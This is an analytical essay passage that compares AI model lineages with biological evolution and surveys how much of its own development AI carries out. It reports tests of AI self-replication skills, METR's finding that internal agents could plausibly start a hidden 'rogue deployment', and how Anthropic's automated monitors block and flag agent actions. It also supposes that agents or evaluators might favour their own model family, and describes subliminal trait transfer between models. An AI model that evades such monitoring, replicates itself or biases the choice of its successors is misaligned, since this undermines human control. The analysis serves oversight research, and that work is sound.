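Researchers can study descent more easily among published models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a derivative can tag it with the name of the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep.

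To measure resemblance, they compared the models' metadata, short text records that list features such as task, licence and languages. They counted how often each word appeared in each record, gave rarer words more weight, and calculated how closely the records matched. A score of 0 meant two records had no words in common. This analysis covered only fine-tuned models and their relatives.

Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If two siblings each changed a random 10% of their parent's features, each would share 90% with the parent but only about 81% with the other sibling. Siblings must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

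This may reflect the labels more than the models. Fine-tuning software often writes a model's description, and about 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Two models made with the same software could have similar descriptions even if training had changed their weights in different ways. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks. The tag would make siblings look more alike unless the researchers removed it.

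Laufer and colleagues also found consistent trends from parent to offspring. About 15% of offspring had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, even though the parent's licence may sometimes have forbidden the change. Offspring listed fewer languages than their parents and tended towards English alone, and their descriptions were about half as long. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain these trends.

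Such pressures may exist, but the trends are not evidence of natural selection. The Price equation puts changes between parent and offspring in its last term, separate from selection. If every model had exactly one offspring and developers always gave it a more permissive licence, permissive licences would become common even though no model left more offspring than any other. To show selection, researchers would have to show that models with permissive licences leave more offspring because of those licences.

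### Inherited abilities and short lineages

In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same dataset to track the ability to handle images as well as text, a trait that depends more on the model itself. Only 50 (0.2%) of the 22,928 models fine-tuned from text-generating parents had labels for tasks that combine images and text, compared with 1,005 (66%) of the 1,526 models fine-tuned from parents with such labels.

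This is better evidence of heredity than similar wording, because a language model usually needs an extra component to handle images, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add one. Cebrian still relies on labels, some of which may be wrong, and about 60% of image-and-text models had no recorded parent. A few models had a very large influence, with one accounting for 28% of the fine-tuning links between image-and-text models. Biologists call this a founder effect, where a population's traits depend heavily on the few individuals that started it.

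Wei and colleagues asked whether developers build on derivatives or go back to the original. For each model that had both a parent and offspring, they looked at models released in the following 90 days and calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

Here X is the number of new models built only on the derivative, Z the number built only on its parent, and Y the number built on both. If three new models build only on the derivative, two only on its parent and one on both, the score is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The average over 29,286 models was −0.53, so developers mostly built on the parent.

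Those 29,286 models are fewer than one in twenty of the derivatives in the network, and the rest had no recorded offspring. Improvements can build up by selection only if the offspring of successful models have offspring themselves, but most of these lineages end after one step.

Hugging Face's records miss some of the most important lines of descent. Wei and colleagues note that Qwen3 clearly continues from Qwen2, but the records don't link them. Researchers are working on methods that infer descent from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each model has one parent and that no generation is missing from the data. Neither assumption is safe on Hugging Face, where developers merge models and often don't record a parent.

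### Inheritance through training data

In distillation, developers choose which abilities to pass on, but training data can also carry traits that nobody intended to copy. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those sequences, which never mention cats. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats as well.

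Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open-weight Qwen model. It generally did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. If that holds widely, traits pass this way mainly between closely related models.

The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. If this is right, the effect may not occur when developers train a whole model. But developers often use LoRA to make adapters, the most common derivatives in Wei and colleagues' count, so the effect could still matter there. Outsiders can't easily settle the question for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning.

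Subliminal learning shows that a model can inherit a trait without its trainers noticing. But the trait in these experiments, a fondness for cats, has no obvious effect on how often people copy a model, and the experiments followed it through a single round of training.

### Comparison with a biological scaffold

| | Mats on reeds | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patches | Gaps between reeds | Separate files, which anyone may combine | Separate companies, which learn from one another |
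| Bottleneck | One founding cell | Usually one parent; several for a merge | One version chosen for release |
| Birth and death | A mat collapses and frees its reed | New files appear and old ones usually remain | The developer releases and retires versions |
| Resemblance to parent | The founder comes from the parent mat | Offspring start from the parent's weights | Depends on what the developer reuses |

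Model lineages are only weakly separated. The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network contains 299,490 models, or 44% of the total, joined by 324,020 links. If each model had at most one parent, there could be no more than 299,489 links, so at least 24,531 of them give a model an additional parent. Distillation mixes lineages further and often leaves no record. This mixing may weaken selection among lineages, as pooling the propagules did in the mat experiments.

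A fine-tuned model goes through a very narrow bottleneck, since it starts from a single set of weights. In the patch model, a bottleneck matters because it separates fast cells from slow ones. But the running copies of one AI model normally have identical weights, so a bottleneck has little variation to sort.

Another difference is that a new mat needs a bare reed, while a new model on Hugging Face doesn't need an old one to disappear. Hugging Face reports that interest in a model lasts about six weeks on average, yet according to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022. Closed models are more like the mats in this respect, because a company has limited servers and can free some by retiring an old model.

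Continual retraining makes generations of AI models hard to count. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, and each update could count as a new generation or as a change within one long-lived model. In the mat experiments, by contrast, a generation clearly begins when a single cell starts a new mat.

It is also unclear what the particle and the collective would be. If the particle is a running copy, the collective could be all the copies of one model. But running copies don't divide, because software loads each one from a stored file. If the particle is a model, the collective could be a family such as Qwen. Models in a family vary and have offspring, but families don't found new families in any regular way. The collective could also be a team of AI agents, since people could copy the whole team with its instructions and memory, but the family-tree studies don't cover such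 teams. These studies document properties of individual models, not of any collective, so they don't show an evolutionary transition in individuality.

### Popularity and control over copying

Published models have at least some Darwinian-like properties. People and platforms copy them, and through this copying the models vary, leave different numbers of offspring and pass on some of their features. The number of offspring varies widely. By August 2026 Hugging Face had counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models had. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day.

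Inherited traits may explain only part of this success. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* describes a cycle in which developers adopt a model family and build derivatives, which attract more users. A family could therefore spread partly because it is already widely used. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. Alibaba decides all three, and none of them gives a model control over its own copying.

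GPT-4o is a more difficult case. Many of the users who wanted it back liked its warm manner, so its behaviour affected how long it stayed in ChatGPT. If companies often kept models for this reason, selection could favour models that encourage attachment. Models would then become better at inducing people to copy them, as viruses induce cells to copy them, though companies would still decide which models to run.

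A model can be popular without being able to act. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It can't write a sentence or run a command, so control over its own copying can't explain its popularity.

Coding agents could influence which models are copied and fine-tuned, because they can choose which ones to download. An agent asked to pick a model to fine-tune might favour models from its own family. Researchers could test this by offering agents equally good models from several families, hiding the names in half the trials, and recording the choices. Hugging Face's public data can't be used to test this because they show which agents make requests, but not which models those agents request.

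## Measurements of how much of their own production AI systems carry out

To produce a new AI model, someone has to do research and write code, train the model, choose which version to keep, copy the weights onto machines that can run them, and supply chips and electricity. In endosymbiosis, hosts took over their partners' functions at different times and in no fixed order. AI systems could likewise take on some parts of this work long before others. Most published measurements cover research and code, and most come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

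### Code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. The figure counts lines of code in production that Anthropic could trace to Claude.

Claude's true share of the code was probably higher. Anthropic says that a typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written a fifth of that, each engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, which is hard to believe because engineers now spend much of their time directing Claude. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's code and that other software generated some of the rest.

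By September, Claude's share had passed 90%, and in the third quarter the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Both figures come from Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026).

The volume of code is a poor measure of progress, though. Anthropic called even the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

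Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. People still review code too, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

### Who leads the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

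| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

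In February the share at AL4 was below 1%. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. The models could easily miss a decision that someone made in conversation and never wrote down. But a rater that always gave Claude too much credit would inflate both figures, so that bias alone wouldn't explain the rise.

The word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition does, since a person still sets the task and supervises it. A later Anthropic study gives a better idea of how much the agents rely on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that the agents' total working hours passed employees' in March 2026, but that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as instructions or approval. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising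 AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

OpenAI reports a capability rather than a share of work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

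### Research with and without a score

In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring scale, on which 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

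Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that had no such score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

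The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their judgment was much worse. One agent planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way.

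Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Such a bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance either.

Agents therefore seem to do well when they can measure their progress, and much worse when they have to decide what would count as progress. How far this limits them depends on what AI development consists of. Anthropic argues that it is mostly incremental work in which engineers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI systems could do most of the work even if they never write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

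Anthropic also has some evidence on models' judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

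But Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the best model's suggestions would win roughly 42% of the time. Models at this level can help researchers catch mistakes, but they would often make things worse if they made every decision.

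### How much faster the work goes

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's surveys in May and recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. In October, staff who used the company's best internal model put the gain at around 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

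METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly to AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

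Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public must rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

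Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on research labor L, whether human or AI, and on the computing power C available for research and development:

speed of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

The rate of progress doubles if research labor and computing power for experiments both double, but rises by only 46% if labor alone doubles, because researchers still have to wait for machines to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power to match. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments.

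Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for measuring how much of their own production AI systems carry out, since AI systems didn't supply the extra machines. One could still argue that AI deserves some credit for the extra computing power too, if the company bought it because AI had made research faster.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Suppose AI speeds up research by 20%, the resulting better models add another 10 percentage points, the next ones add 5, and so on. Research then levels off at about 40% faster than it was without AI. For the acceleration to continue without other help, each round would have to add at least as much as the last. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.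 The two findings are compatible because people can keep adding computing power even if the feedback loops can't sustain themselves.

### Training and choosing a version

AI systems now help with several steps of training. Anthropic states in its filing that Claude generates and processes training data. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so real training has not sped up nearly as much.

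Models also help when training goes wrong. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. It found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. This is closer to one AI model producing another. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this work. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

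No comparable figure exists for AI systems' share in choosing which version to keep. Anthropic uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, which provide some of the evidence for the choice, but people decide what to release. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, automates the choice itself, though parts of its search process stay fixed.

Choosing among candidate versions of a model is selection in the evolutionary sense, so even a small influence over the choice could matter. An AI evaluator that favored models similar to itself would affect which successors were kept, even if a person made the final decision. Developers could check for this bias by having evaluators from several model families rank the same candidates.

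### Copying the weights

Companies already automate most of the copying of their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this automation gives the models no control over the process.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI systems have the component skills they would need to replicate themselves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported that their success rate in controlled settings had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute judged at the time that systems were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

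One reason for caution is that a system would need to succeed at every step. With a 60% chance at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Repeated attempts would improve those odds, although defenders would reduce them. Even a complete success would produce a single copy rather than a lasting population.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a more recent study of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally as AI agents. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This is more worrying than success on separate skills, but the agents would start inside a company that already gives them computers, and being able to start such a deployment doesn't mean they could keep it going.

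How long a misbehaving agent lasted would depend on how quickly people noticed it. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, which implies over 21,000 blocked actions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Humans can still withdraw an agent's permissions, but they rely on software to detect when they should.

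### Chips and power

AI systems can decide how to use computing power, but people supply it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used credit from the researchers to rent machines, and decided which experiments to run on them. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing and expanding electricity grids among the things that could hold back AI progress, however capable the models become.

This dependence gives people a simple way to intervene, since the owner of a datacenter can shut off the machines an AI system runs on. People have no such control over the sunlight an organism relies on.

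### Ability, delegation and internalization

The self-replication tests and the research experiments measure what a system can do when asked, while Anthropic's index and its share of code measure how much work people have handed over. Internalization would require control that persists when people withdraw permission and that later models inherit. If Anthropic blocked Claude from its systems, the 26% in its index would fall to zero, although Claude would be as capable as before.

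Even at a score of AL5, a company could still be letting AI do all the work while keeping the power to stop it. Similarly, no one could have predicted from the rising share of spores with bacteria in Giger and colleagues' experiment that the fungus would soon lose the bacteria without the sorting machine.

None of these measurements tests whether a model inherits control over its role in building the next one. To inherit that control, a new model would have to get something from its predecessor that let it keep the role without fresh permission. Anthropic's statement in its filing that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next" could be misread as describing a trait passed from parent to offspring. New versions probably do inherit much of the ability, through shared methods and training data, but each version helps to build the next because staff give it the task and the access.

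These measurements are better evidence of how much companies depend on AI. In April 2026 the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, passed its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards. If employees gradually lose the skills to do the work themselves, withdrawing AI systems' permission to do it will become harder, and a company might hesitate to do so even after a warning sign. AI systems could then keep their role for a long time without controlling anything, much as bacteria became necessary to the *Rhizopus* fungus without taking over its reproduction.

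Companies could measure this dependence by occasionally having a team work without AI and recording how much longer the work took.
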